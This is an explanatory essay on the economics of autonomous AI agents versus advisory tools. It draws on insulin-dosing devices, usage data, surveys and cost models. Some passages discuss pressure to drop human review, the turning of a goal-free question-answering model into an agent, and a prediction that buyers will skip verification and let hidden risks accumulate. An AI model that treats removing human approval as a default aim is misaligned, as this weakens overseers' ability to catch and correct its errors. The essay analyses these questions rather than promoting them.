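# Why markets favor autonomous AI agents over advisory tools, and what could shift it

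## What separates an advisory tool from an autonomous agent

An advisory AI tool gives information or a recommendation and leaves the action to a person. A navigation app, for example, suggests a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. An autonomous agent chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, as when a program books a flight or changes the flow of a drug into a patient's vein. An organization may use both, sometimes for the same job.

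The difference matters to people who study AI risk because a person who receives advice can refuse it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the leading AI companies increasingly focus on general-purpose agents, and they propose building systems that explain the world instead of acting in it. Much of the evidence on whether anyone would pay for such systems comes from hospitals and factories, where people have worked with computer advice for decades.

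### Two steps, one of them shared

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the difference between a tool and an agent in terms that later writers still quote. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticized a charity that worked on the dangers of very powerful AI, partly for neglecting this difference. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another.

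On his account, both kinds of system start by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given the existing data D. A tool then summarizes the result for a person, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions also score well. An agent executes A. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can use it to build either a tool or an agent. Watson, the IBM system that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers, but it could have listed its top candidates with a score beside each.

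The distinction depends largely on scoring the options before executing any of them. Karnofsky thought intelligence probably does involve this, though he was not highly confident. He also treated the data, D, as fixed, which suits a route planner better than a system that needs what it learns from each action for its next calculation. He answered that a tool could recommend gathering more data, and that people could let it skip particular reviews once those reviews had shown that it worked as intended. Skipping reviews in this way would gradually turn a tool into an agent. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that markets will push systems to become agents whatever their designers intend.

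### The stages between advice and full autonomy

One example is a program that doses insulin for a patient in intensive care. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar dangerously, so somebody has to keep measuring it and adjusting the drip. The program calculates a new rate for the pump from the patient's weight, recent glucose readings, nutrition and the insulin already given. Real devices exist at every stage between recommending that rate to a clinician and setting it automatically.

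An advisory tool recommends an action and leaves a person to carry it out. *Design and implementation of GRIP* (Vogelzang, Zijlstra and Nijsten, 2005) describes software for a surgical intensive care unit in Groningen that fetched glucose values from the laboratory database, asked the nurse for further clinical details, and then advised a pump rate and a time for the next blood sample. The nurse was responsible for acting on this advice.

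At the next stage, a person approves each action. In *Glucose control in intensive care*, Amrein, Kachel and colleagues (2014) studied a commercial device that connects the dosing software to the pumps. An alarm sounds when a sample is due. The nurse measures the patient's glucose and types it in, and the software proposes a rate. Once the nurse confirms the rate, the pump switches to it automatically. The nurse can still overrule the proposal. This seems a small change from GRIP, where the nurse sets the pump, but it probably makes agreeing with the software less work than disagreeing.

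Under bounded autonomy, the system acts alone within limits a person has set, and asks or stops before going beyond them. A hospital might let the program change the rate by up to two units an hour and require it to call a nurse for larger changes. The insulin pumps that people with diabetes wear at home come close to this. *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of the approved systems, describes algorithms that use glucose sensor readings to adjust delivery every 5 to 10 minutes, aiming for a target the wearer can change. The wearer must still tell the pump about meals, which is why engineers call these systems "hybrid."

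A fully autonomous system needs no human input during routine treatment. In *Feasibility of fully automated closed-loop glucose control using continuous subcutaneous glucose measurements*, Leelarathna, English and colleagues (2013) gave an algorithm control of both insulin and a sugar solution that counteracts it, guided by a sensor under the patient's skin and without nurse input. Usage still varies, and *Fully closed-loop systems*, a review of insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes, calls the term in its title contested.

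Researchers have divided this range many times. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea machines. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the approver level, the agent works alone and turns to the user only when it is stuck, lacks a password or is about to do something consequential, so this level belongs under bounded autonomy. A system that proposes every action and waits for approval is at the bottom of the scale, with the user as operator.

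Medicine's own labels can mislead a reader even more. The American Medical Association maintains the codes that American doctors use to report their services. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, and divides "autonomous" into three levels. Level I software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician decides whether to follow the recommendation. In ordinary language that is an advisory tool, yet a program that recommends insulin doses without controlling a pump could have "autonomous" in its billing code. Level II software gives notice of an action, allows a reasonable opportunity to stop it, and goes ahead if no one does. Only Level III software starts treatment automatically and continues until a clinician intervenes.

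The word "agent" is similarly broad. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. A company that reports buying agents may have bought software that stops for permission at every step, so sales figures alone don't show how autonomous the software is.

### Open loop and closed loop

Control engineers describe the same distinction with the older terms "closed loop" and "open loop." *Simulations for Mechanical Ventilation in Children* (Flechelles, Ho and colleagues, 2013) explains them using software that manages a breathing machine. In a closed loop, the computer carries out its own recommendation without the caregiver, while in an open loop the caregiver decides whether to approve it. The paper equates open-loop software with clinical decision support, the usual name for software that gives clinicians patient-specific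 recommendations or warnings.

A closed loop needs a few physical parts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), lists sensors, control algorithms and actuators, the last being whatever delivers the drug or energy. For insulin, the sensor reads the patient's glucose, the algorithm compares the reading with the target, the pump changes its rate, and the next reading shows what the change did. *Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationship of anesthetic drugs*, a review, likens this to an autopilot. Probably the simplest algorithm it describes is a standard one from industry, which amounts to:

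rate = a × (gap now) + b × (gap added up over time) + c × (speed at which the gap is changing)

Here the gap is the difference between the measured value and the target, and a, b and c are constants that engineers tune. The formula is the same whether a person or a machine carries out the result. In an open loop, the nurse reads the rate and sets the pump, so if another patient needs the nurse for twenty minutes, the correction is delayed by that long.

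Engineers also use "open loop" in a stricter sense, to mean that no feedback reaches the algorithm. *A Review of Modern Control Strategies for Clinical Evaluation of Propofol Anesthesia* applies the term to pumps that hold an anesthetic at a level the anesthesiologist has chosen. Such a pump adjusts its own flow without anyone approving each change, but it is open loop because it relies on a model of a typical patient and doesn't correct for how this patient responds. Someone choosing between advice and autonomy needs to know instead who carries out the command.

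### The same model in two products

Because advisory tools and autonomous agents share the same calculation, a vendor can often sell it as either. Flechelles and colleagues note that a single computer protocol can run in open-loop mode, closed-loop mode or both. *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared the two modes directly, using one commercial system for the anesthetic propofol in both.

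Feng and colleagues make the same point about language models. They imagine an agent asked to explain what generative AI has done to the American economy, and vary the user's role while keeping the model, software tools and request fixed. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms and summarizes the reports the user opens. When the user is an observer, the agent finds the literature, downloads the data, runs the analysis and hands over a finished report. They conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the system is.

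The person in an open loop usually does more than approve the tool's recommendations, so making the tool autonomous means replacing that other work too. With the device that Amrein and colleagues studied, the nurse also measured the patient's glucose and entered the reading. A version without the nurse needs a continuous sensor and a way to catch false readings. The FDA warns that reducing clinicians' involvement can create new hazards, including flaws in the algorithm. An autonomous product may well cost more to build and test than an advisory version, but less to run.

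"Advisory" describes how people deploy a system, regardless of how it was built. AI built to answer, predict or explain without pursuing goals through its own actions is called non-agentic AI. Bengio and colleagues break agency into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, all of which come in degrees. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns only to assign accurate probabilities to what it observes is not, though it would acquire a preference if its developers artificially counted one kind of case twice.

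By this test, an advisory product can have an agentic model inside it. According to Bengio and colleagues, a language model trained only to predict human text has no goals of its own, but developers usually train it further with instructions and human ratings, which typically gives it some. If a hospital uses that model only to display insulin doses on a screen, the product is advisory even though the model is agentic. A non-agentic model can also become part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues want a system that takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. They concede that a user could turn even this system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, having other software carry out the replies, and feeding the results back in. Removing a product's power to act is therefore a weaker safeguard than building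 a model without goals, but even a model without goals needs someone to control what other software does with its answers.

### Who pays, who uses, and what to count

A hospital buys the insulin program, and its nurses use it. Factories divide the roles in much the same way. The nurse sees one more alarm on a busy shift, while the hospital sees staffing costs, patients' results and the risk of a lawsuit. The AMA's three categories also serve several parties. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, they help physicians judge how much oversight a program needs and help payers align coverage with what it does. When someone pays for a chatbot and uses it alone, the buyer is also the user, so inferences from one to the other are safer.

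Most studies of computer advice measure what users do, but their measures differ. Uptake is the share of eligible occasions on which anyone uses the tool. The override rate is the share of displayed recommendations or warnings that the user dismisses or acts against, and acceptance is the share the user follows. Benefit is whether the patient, or the industrial plant, ends up better off. Suppose that insulin needs adjusting 200 times in a week and the nurses open the program 80 times, so uptake is 40%. If they set a different rate from the one recommended on 20 of those 80 occasions, the override rate is 25% and acceptance is 75%. The nurses therefore used the program's rate on only 60 of the 200 occasions. If they would have chosen the same rate anyway on 50 of those 60, the program changed ten decisions, or 5% of the total. These figures don't show whether the patients benefited from those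 changes.

*Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) defines uptake as the number of times clinicians used a system divided by the number of times they could have. It accepts figures measured by event, patient or clinician. At the clinician level, a provider counts as a user after interacting with the system once. If every nurse in the invented hospital opened the program at least once that week, uptake there would be 100% by clinician and 40% by event. Uptake is also harder to distinguish from override when warnings appear automatically, because one of the paper's event-level measures is the share of alerts that clinicians respond to.

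An override may be right, because the nurse may know that the patient is about to stop eating. Or it may reflect algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm outperforms people, especially after seeing it err. High acceptance can likewise reflect either good advice or automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking.

These figures don't measure what buyers want. A hospital whose nurses ignore the insulin program could retrain them, buy a better advisory program, cancel the contract or pay for a pump that adjusts itself, and low uptake doesn't show which it would prefer. If buyers do prefer autonomous systems, it could be because the systems work better. A pump that corrects sooner, for example, might keep patients in the safe range for more hours. Buyers might also want to save labor, in which case a hospital would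 pay for the self-adjusting pump even if patients did no better, as long as nurses got their time back. Or buyers may have paid for advice that went unused and concluded that only automatic action would get them anything for their money. It is also possible that vendors are driving the shift, since they decide what to build, what to advertise and which settings are the default. The remedy depends on the reason. A better screen might get nurses to follow advice they ignore because it is awkward to use, but it would do little for a hospital that wants fewer people watching pumps.

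## What buyers of AI systems choose in 2025 and 2026

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle whether buyers prefer autonomous agents to advisory tools. The Anthropic Economic Index, a regular series of reports on how people use Anthropic's Claude models, reports that automated uses outnumbered collaborative ones by more than six to one in business traffic from August 2025. This looks like strong evidence that buyers prefer autonomy, but Anthropic's records stop before anyone acts on Claude's answer. Surveys from 2026 seem to show the opposite, since few shoppers would let an AI complete a purchase and many firms want a person to approve what their agents do. However, most of the survey questions are about how much freedom an agent should have, not whether people would rather buy advice.

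### What Anthropic counts as automation

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compared use of Claude through Claude.ai, the app in which a person types to the model, with use through the API, which lets a company's own software send Claude requests and receive replies. Of the API transcripts sampled, 77% showed automation and 12% showed augmentation. On Claude.ai the split was nearly even, with automation at 49%.

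Claude assigned each transcript to one of five types. Automation covers "directive" use, in which someone hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, and "feedback loops," in which the person hands over the task but comments on the results. Augmentation covers learning (asking for an explanation), task iteration (working on something together) and validation (asking Claude to check one's own work). The line between a feedback loop and task iteration seems thin, and the automation share depends on which model does the sorting. When Appel and colleagues used an older Claude model to sort the August conversations, the share on Claude.ai was 45% instead of 49%.

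These types don't separate advisory tools from autonomous agents. Suppose a hospital's software sends a patient's glucose readings to Claude and shows the nurse the insulin dose that comes back. The transcript contains one complete request and answer, so a classifier would probably label it directive, which counts as automation. Yet the product is an advisory tool, because the nurse still decides whether to give the dose. Conversely, a classifier might label a session as augmentation because a programmer keeps discussing the project with an agent, even though the agent edits files by itself.

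API traffic also leans toward automation by design. As Appel and colleagues explain, a business supplies the context, Claude does the task, and the output goes straight to end users or into another system. A company that wanted its staff to consult Claude would more likely buy them subscriptions to the app, and the API figures would then omit their conversations. Anthropic counted transcripts rather than customers, so a firm that sends Claude 10,000 invoices a day weighs far more in the figures than one whose analysts ask it ten questions. API customers were also unusual firms, since only 9.7% of American firms reported using AI to produce goods or services in a Census Bureau survey from the same month.

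The 77% figure is still evidence of what buyers choose, because API customers build their own products around the model. They, not Anthropic, decided that nobody would take part in the exchange. They don't seem to have chosen mainly on price. The tasks they used the model for most tended to cost more than the tasks they used it for less, and Appel and colleagues infer that the model's capabilities and the value of automating a task matter more than the running cost. If so, an advisory tool probably won't win these customers just by being cheaper.

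Another finding suggests that advice might keep an advantage in some complex tasks. Customers who used Claude for complex tasks tended to give it long inputs, but some of the information such tasks need isn't written down. A sales strategy for a major client, for instance, depends partly on what the account executives know about the people involved. An executive who reads a draft strategy can correct it from memory, while an agent acting alone would lack that knowledge. This advantage may shrink as companies put more of their knowledge into databases.

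### The later editions

Automation on Claude.ai rose from 41% in January 2025 to 49% in August. By November it had fallen to 45%, with augmentation at 52%, as Anthropic (2026) reported in the January edition, *Economic primitives*. The company thought new features such as file creation and persistent memory might have encouraged people to work alongside Claude, but it still judged the underlying trend to be toward automation. The fall is no bigger than the difference between the two classifiers, so it is probably weak evidence of a change in how people use Claude. The trade publication PPC Land puts augmentation at 53% for February 2026, almost unchanged from November.

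API traffic changed more. In the March edition, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) reported that automation there had "decreased sharply" by February. By then Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made up a large share of the API sample. It splits a programming job into many small requests, and Anthropic labels each as a distinct task, so measured automation could have fallen even if businesses were using the agent more. PPC Land also attributes the drop to a shift in how workflows are classified.

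A more informative result in the same edition is that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to iterate with Claude and much less likely to hand it whole tasks. Their conversations also succeeded more often, by about five percentage points on Claude's own assessment, or three to four after adjusting for the task and other differences. Appel and colleagues had found a similar pattern across countries, where higher use per person went with less delegation even after they accounted for the mix of tasks. Both results count against the idea that people naturally delegate more as they get used to AI, a possibility Anthropic had raised earlier. Another possible explanation is that some of the people keenest to delegate had taken their work elsewhere, since coding was moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code at the time.

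The June 2026 edition comes closer to measuring autonomy. Anthropic (2026) rated how much each conversation left to Claude's judgment, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of work. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. A gap of 0.26 points remained when the comparison was limited to one model, Sonnet, and Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. But the scale measures Claude's discretion over the output, not its power to act on it, so a person may still decide whether to publish a blog post that Claude wrote from a single prompt.

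### Firms that want a person to approve

The technology news site VentureBeat asked firms that deploy autonomous agents whether they let agents make changes, without human review, to software that customers already use. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 75% either allowed certain changes after automated tests alone or were engineering their systems to allow them within a year. In August the figure was 56%. This included 32% that already allowed such changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% that were still building toward it. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August.

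The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16% worked for organizations with no autonomous agents, so the 56% is a share of about 118 people. Respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and July's were a separate group. More of August's respondents had the final say on AI purchases (53%, against 44% in July), but that doesn't explain the fall, because the figure also fell among those people, from 88% to 61%. Still, firms seldom rewrite their release policies in a month, so some of the change probably comes from who happened to answer. Plumb notes that the data don't establish a cause. One plausible reason for caution is that automated tests miss problems. Among respondents whose organizations test AI before deployment, 61% said that in the previous year an agent or AI feature had passed testing and then caused a failure that customers saw.

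These firms had not gone back to advisory tools. More than four in five August respondents worked for organizations that deployed autonomous agents. Under bounded autonomy, an agent can write and test a change by itself and then wait for a person to release it. Many of these buyers seem not to trust an agent to authorize its own work, which is a much smaller objection than preferring a tool that only advises.

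By August 2026, hours worked by interactive AI agents at Anthropic outnumbered employees' hours six to one, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic makes and sells agents, so it is hardly a typical buyer, and the figure is better evidence of what is feasible than of what buyers generally want.

### Shoppers who want to press the button

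Consumers pay for their own purchases, which makes their answers easier to interpret. The consulting firm Accenture surveyed 25,590 people in 16 countries for Accenture's *The future consumer speaks through their AI agent. Are you listening?* (2026). The survey ran online in January 2026 with what Chain Store Age describes as a representative sample. Willingness fell steeply as the agent gained control:

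| What the agent would do | Share willing |
|---|---|
| Handle routine tasks, such as negotiating a deal or resolving a complaint, acting strictly on instruction | 74% |
| Decide what to buy, with the consumer making the payment | 32% |
| Make fully autonomous purchases | 9% |

An agent that negotiates a deal is acting, even if it follows instructions closely. The 74% therefore support bounded autonomy, and counting them as customers for advice would be a mistake. Accenture also reports that 74% would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them. That is hard to reconcile with the 9%, unless people answer a question about trust quite differently from one about handing over the payment.

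The research firm Gartner (2026) got a similar result from 322 American consumers, also in January. Even for cheap, low-stakes goods such as household supplies, no more than 11% were willing to let AI make the purchase decision. Respondents were more receptive to tools that help with research and comparison, and Gartner recommends that marketers prioritize those tools. This is probably the clearest sign in these surveys that people want advisory products for their own sake.

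People who refuse to give an agent blanket permission might still let it act alone in particular cases. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, gave fifteen people descriptions of possible purchases, 270 in all, with details like the price, the return policy and what reviewers had written. Each person played the shopper and chose the most the agent was allowed to do: not buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. "Confirm first" was the most common answer, but answers varied with the details. For example, people were more cautious when the sale was final or when the product information didn't address the shopper's main worry.

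The participants disagreed with one another, but each was fairly consistent. After 30 to 40 of a person's answers, a simple program could predict the rest with a median score of 0.79. The study had only fifteen participants, all playing invented shoppers, and two of them are now on the paper's research team, so we can't conclude much about the public from it. If the result holds up, though, it is bad for advisory shopping tools, because an agent that learned when to ask could satisfy many of the people who now refuse autonomous purchases. For now, actual behavior seems to match the surveys. Shimizu and colleagues note that shopping platforms offering checkout by agents have seen limited uptake.

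### Everyday tasks and paid work

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, between April and July 2026, about 45 tasks ranging from booking travel to coping with emotional distress. Each person rated nine tasks. For each task, they imagined an AI that could do it completely, then answered "how much of the task would you want it to do?" They chose "the entire amount" 15% of the time, "a lot" 26%, "a moderate amount" 26%, "a little" 18% and "none" 16%. People were most willing to hand over communication tasks, where a quarter of the answers were "the entire amount," compared with 11% for workplace tasks.

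The question doesn't cover who has the final say. Someone may want an AI to do all the work of finding a flight and still want to approve the booking. Wheeler and colleagues therefore asked everyone who accepted some automation to describe how the AI should do the task. In about 66% of the usable answers, people asked for help or guidance. In 48% they asked the AI to carry the task out, and in 26% they asked for both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favored bounded autonomy. One respondent wanted an AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment."

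The counts don't fully support that conclusion. Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the person. Other respondents may have taken their own approval for granted or not thought about it. Asking everyone directly would have given clearer evidence.

Survey respondents also said how much they would pay for an AI service, which brings the survey closer to evidence on buying. The median offer was $10 as a one-time payment or $5 a month, and about 30% of the monthly offers were zero. People who wanted more of a task automated were more likely to offer to pay, but among those who did, wanting more automation didn't predict a significantly higher offer. Expected savings predicted both whether people would pay and how much. These respondents seem to have found autonomy worth paying for mainly when they expected it to save them money. They were probably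 friendlier to AI than a random sample would be, with 62% reporting a positive attitude toward it.

At work, the person who uses an AI system usually isn't the one who pays for it. Wheeler and colleagues cite an audit by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 occupations, in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary. An employer who buys software to save labor has no obvious reason to pay for that extra control. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring, which suggests that saving labor matters to some buyers. A survey could therefore find that workers strongly prefer advisory tools even in an industry where employers keep buying agents.

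### Demand, or the industry's direction

Buyers can only choose among products that exist. In a Gulf Times op-ed, the economist Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 Nobel laureate, says the central question is whether the tech industry is trying to develop "AI as adviser" or "autonomous AI." He favors advisers, arguing that autonomous agents would automate more jobs and that people learn and find purpose partly by making their own decisions. If the industry has already settled on agents, strong sales of agents don't show that buyers would have turned down equally good advisers.

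Acemoglu offers no evidence about what buyers want, but one of his arguments implies that they have their own reasons to choose autonomy. He imagines a company that bargains with a supplier through an agent trained never to compromise. An advisory tool might recommend the same hard line, but a human would make the final decision, and the supplier could hope to persuade that person to relent. The agent may get a better price because no human is there to give in, so any company would want one. Once both sides have such agents, Acemoglu expects them to push every conflict to the brink of breakdown. In markets like this, buyers would really want autonomy even though they ended up worse off as a group.

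Vendors also have a reason to prefer agents. Anthropic charges API customers by the token, a small unit of text, so longer jobs bring in more money. In the June 2026 data for chat and Cowork, the kinds of output that left more to Claude's judgment tended to use more tokens (a correlation of 0.68). If API customers follow the same pattern, a vendor that charges by the token earns more from autonomous work.

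The usage data fit both explanations. People delegated more in Claude Code than in chat even with the same model, which suggests that a product's design shapes how much autonomy people give it, but programmers may open Claude Code because they already want to delegate. API customers seem to be better evidence for demand because they decide how to use the model, but many presumably build products for other people, which makes them part of the industry whose direction worries Acemoglu.

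An experiment could test whether the industry's choices or customer demand explains why the market favors autonomous agents. A vendor would sell the same model at the same price with an advisory and an autonomous mode, randomly assign each customer one mode as the default, and record which mode the customer was using at renewal. If the industry's choices explain the market, most customers should keep their default. If demand explains it, customers who started in advisory mode should switch much more often than those who started in autonomous mode. The experiment would also have to record how long people spent reading and approving recommendations, because buyers of advisory tools pay for that time as well as for the software.

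## What human approval costs the buyer

Besides the license fee, the buyer of an advisory tool pays someone to read each recommendation, decide whether to follow it, and carry it out. The buyer also gains little from recommendations that nobody uses. An autonomous agent avoids those costs, but the buyer bears the cost of mistakes that a person might have caught. In the example below, ignored advice costs the buyer far more than approval does when people use little of the advice, but approval costs more when they use almost all of it.

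### The slowest step sets the pace

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern bases an economic case for agents on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. If that part takes a share p of the total time and becomes k times faster, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

Gwern's example is a high-frequency trading program, which competes on speed. If human oversight takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed.

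Removing the person, on the other hand, brings a larger gain each time the machine improves. Suppose that the machine and the person start out taking five seconds each:

| Machine's time | Total with approval | Total without approval | Speedup from removing approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 2 times |
| 0.5 seconds | 5.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 11 times |
| 0.05 seconds | 5.05 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 101 times |

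A firm that was content with human approval last year may want to drop it after upgrading its AI, even though the approver works as well as ever. Gwern argues that replacing the person with an AI could be worthwhile even if the AI is worse in many respects, as long as it is better on something important like speed or cost.

But Amdahl's law describes delay, and many buyers care more about volume. A company that handles refund requests can have ten people approving them at once. Each customer still waits for a person, but the company handles ten times as many requests as it would with one approver, and pays more in wages. This works only while the company can find approvers to hire, and Gwern notes that the US Air Force has struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones. The argument is therefore strongest where seconds matter or skilled approvers are scarce, and weak for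 a decision that a company makes once a year.

Human involvement can also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess," in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested, which still helped them win. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this history may be a poor guide to work in which the person knows things the program doesn't.

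Gwern says a driver wants to arrive, and good directions are only a substitute for that. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue similarly in *The Coasean Singularity?* that demand for an agent comes entirely from the result it produces, since nobody enjoys watching it compile a price list for gas grills. They expect people to use agents for decisions they would otherwise make badly, and also for decisions the agent makes no better, or even slightly worse, if it saves enough effort.

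Gwern, who also argues that agents will learn better than tools, allows for exceptions. Regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, and buyers might reject an agent that performed considerably worse. How much worse it would have to be depends on the costs of each option.

### Comparing the two case by case

Consider a hospital that could run its insulin program either way. For an average case in which the insulin needs adjusting, the two versions are worth:

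advice = u(v − (1 − c)e − r) − (1 − u)d

autonomy = v − e − m + s

The values below are for illustration only, and could be in dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| u | Share of advice that nurses use | 0.342 or 0.9 |
| v | Value of the right action, compared with what nurses would do unaided | 10 |
| e | Average loss per case from errors, if nobody checks | 2 |
| c | Share of those errors that a reviewer catches | 0.5 |
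| r | Cost of reading the advice and carrying it out | 3 |
| d | Cost of advice that nurses ignore, such as the time it takes to dismiss | 0.5 |
| m | Cost of monitoring the autonomous version | 1 |
| s | Other labor that the autonomous version releases | 0 |

When nurses use the advice, the hospital gains 10, loses 1 to the errors they miss and spends 3 on their time, leaving 6. When they ignore it, the hospital loses 0.5. The autonomous version acts every time and needs no approval, but all its errors get through. The second formula already leaves out r, so s should include only further savings, such as those from replacing nurses' blood tests with a sensor.

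The lower value of u is the average uptake Kouri and colleagues found in their review of clinical decision support. The higher value represents a tool that people use almost every time. A third row, in which people use every recommendation, shows the cost of approval alone.

| Share of advice used | Value of advice | Value of autonomy | Autonomy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.2% | 1.72 | 7.00 | 5.28 |
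| 90% | 5.35 | 7.00 | 1.65 |
| 100% | 6.00 | 7.00 | 1.00 |

At 34.2% uptake, autonomy leads by 5.28. The lead would be only 1.00 if nurses used all the advice, so the other 4.28 comes from advice they ignore. A vendor who made approval quicker without getting more nurses to use the program would barely narrow the gap. Even if reading and carrying out the advice cost nothing, the advice would be worth only 2.75 at this uptake. At 90% uptake, quicker approval could put advice ahead if r fell from 3 to below about 1.17.

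A cost that falls only on autonomous agents, such as an insurance premium or the expense of getting a regulator's permission, could also make the advisory tool the better buy. It would have to exceed 5.28 per case at the lower uptake, but only 1.65 at the higher one. The more people use the advice, the smaller this extra cost needs to be.

More serious errors would favor advice too, because a reviewer catches some of them. At 90% uptake, advice wins once the average loss from unchecked errors exceeds 5. At 34.2% it has to exceed about 8.4, which is most of the value of the right action. If nurses used every recommendation, the comparison would come down to one condition. Advice is the better buy when:

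c × e > r − m + s

The left side is the value of the errors a reviewer catches. The right side is the cost of approval, minus the cost of monitoring the autonomous version, plus the value of any other labor that version would free up. Here the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. If the autonomous version also freed up labor worth 3 per case, the right side would rise to 5, and even a reviewer who caught every error would not be worth paying for.

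Saving each nurse four minutes an hour benefits the hospital only if it schedules fewer nurses or gives them other useful work. A buyer who expects these savings but can do neither may therefore overestimate s.

The formula also treats ignored advice as a random sample. Nurses may open the program mainly when they are unsure, which is probably when it helps most. If so, the hospital loses less from low uptake than the formula implies. Using an average for e is another weakness, because the same average loss could come from many small mistakes or from one death in several thousand cases. A hospital might pay a great deal for a reviewer who could prevent that death.

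Some tasks probably have a higher e because the buyer's wishes are hard to put into words. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller cares mainly about the price and how long the sale takes, so an agent needs to know only how to trade one against the other. A home buyer might care about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things, and small errors in describing these preferences can add up. Shahidi and colleagues expect the number of things a person cares about to be a key predictor of whether people adopt agents. People might therefore keep using advisory tools longer for buying a house than for selling one.

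### When checking becomes the expensive part

The cost of approval will probably change as AI improves. A nurse can judge an insulin dose in seconds, but checking a program that an agent spent all night writing could take days. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), more computing power and accumulated knowledge make it cheaper to automate a task, but verifying the result gets more expensive when people must wait a long time to learn whether it worked, or when few experts can judge it. According to the paper, easy verification helps explain why chatbots and image generators found customers early, since anyone can see at once whether a picture looks right.

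In the hospital example, using a recommendation is worth 9 before counting the nurse's time. If r exceeds 9, the hospital would lose money every time a nurse followed the advice, so it could either give up on the program or let it act without a check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that buyers will often skip the check, and that hidden risks will build up as a result. This prediction comes from a model and depends partly on who bears the losses. A company that sells software with hidden flaws may pay for only some of the harm, while its customers bear the rest. The company's e is then lower than the true figure, which makes skipping the check look cheaper than it is.

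Companies can also check only some cases, such as a random sample or those where the agent's reported confidence is low. Bounded autonomy works this way. It cuts r roughly in proportion to the number of cases the person no longer sees and, if the limits are well chosen, keeps most of the benefit of catching errors. An advisory tool has to compete with this cheaper supervision as well as with full autonomy.

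### Paying by seat or by result

Companies have usually bought business software by the seat, meaning a license for one person to use it. This suits an advisory tool, which needs a person to advise. Some vendors of agents now charge for each action, each conversation or each problem the agent resolves. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing*, the price list for the company's AI agents, offers several of these at once:

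| What the customer pays for | List price |
|---|---|
| One employee's unmetered use, as an add-on for sales, service or field service | $125 a month |
| One conversation | $2 |
| One problem resolved by the "Help Agent" | $2 |
| 100,000 credits, which the agent spends as it acts | $500 |

A standard action takes 20 credits, or 10 cents, according to Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026).

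The billing unit can change the bill tenfold. In one of Salesforce's examples, a company gets 20 requests a day from customers asking where their orders are. Each request takes two actions, so the agent costs $120 a month in credits. At $2 per conversation, the same 600 monthly requests would cost $1,200. Frontier warns that prices per credit, conversation and resolution aren't directly comparable, because each can cover a different amount of work.

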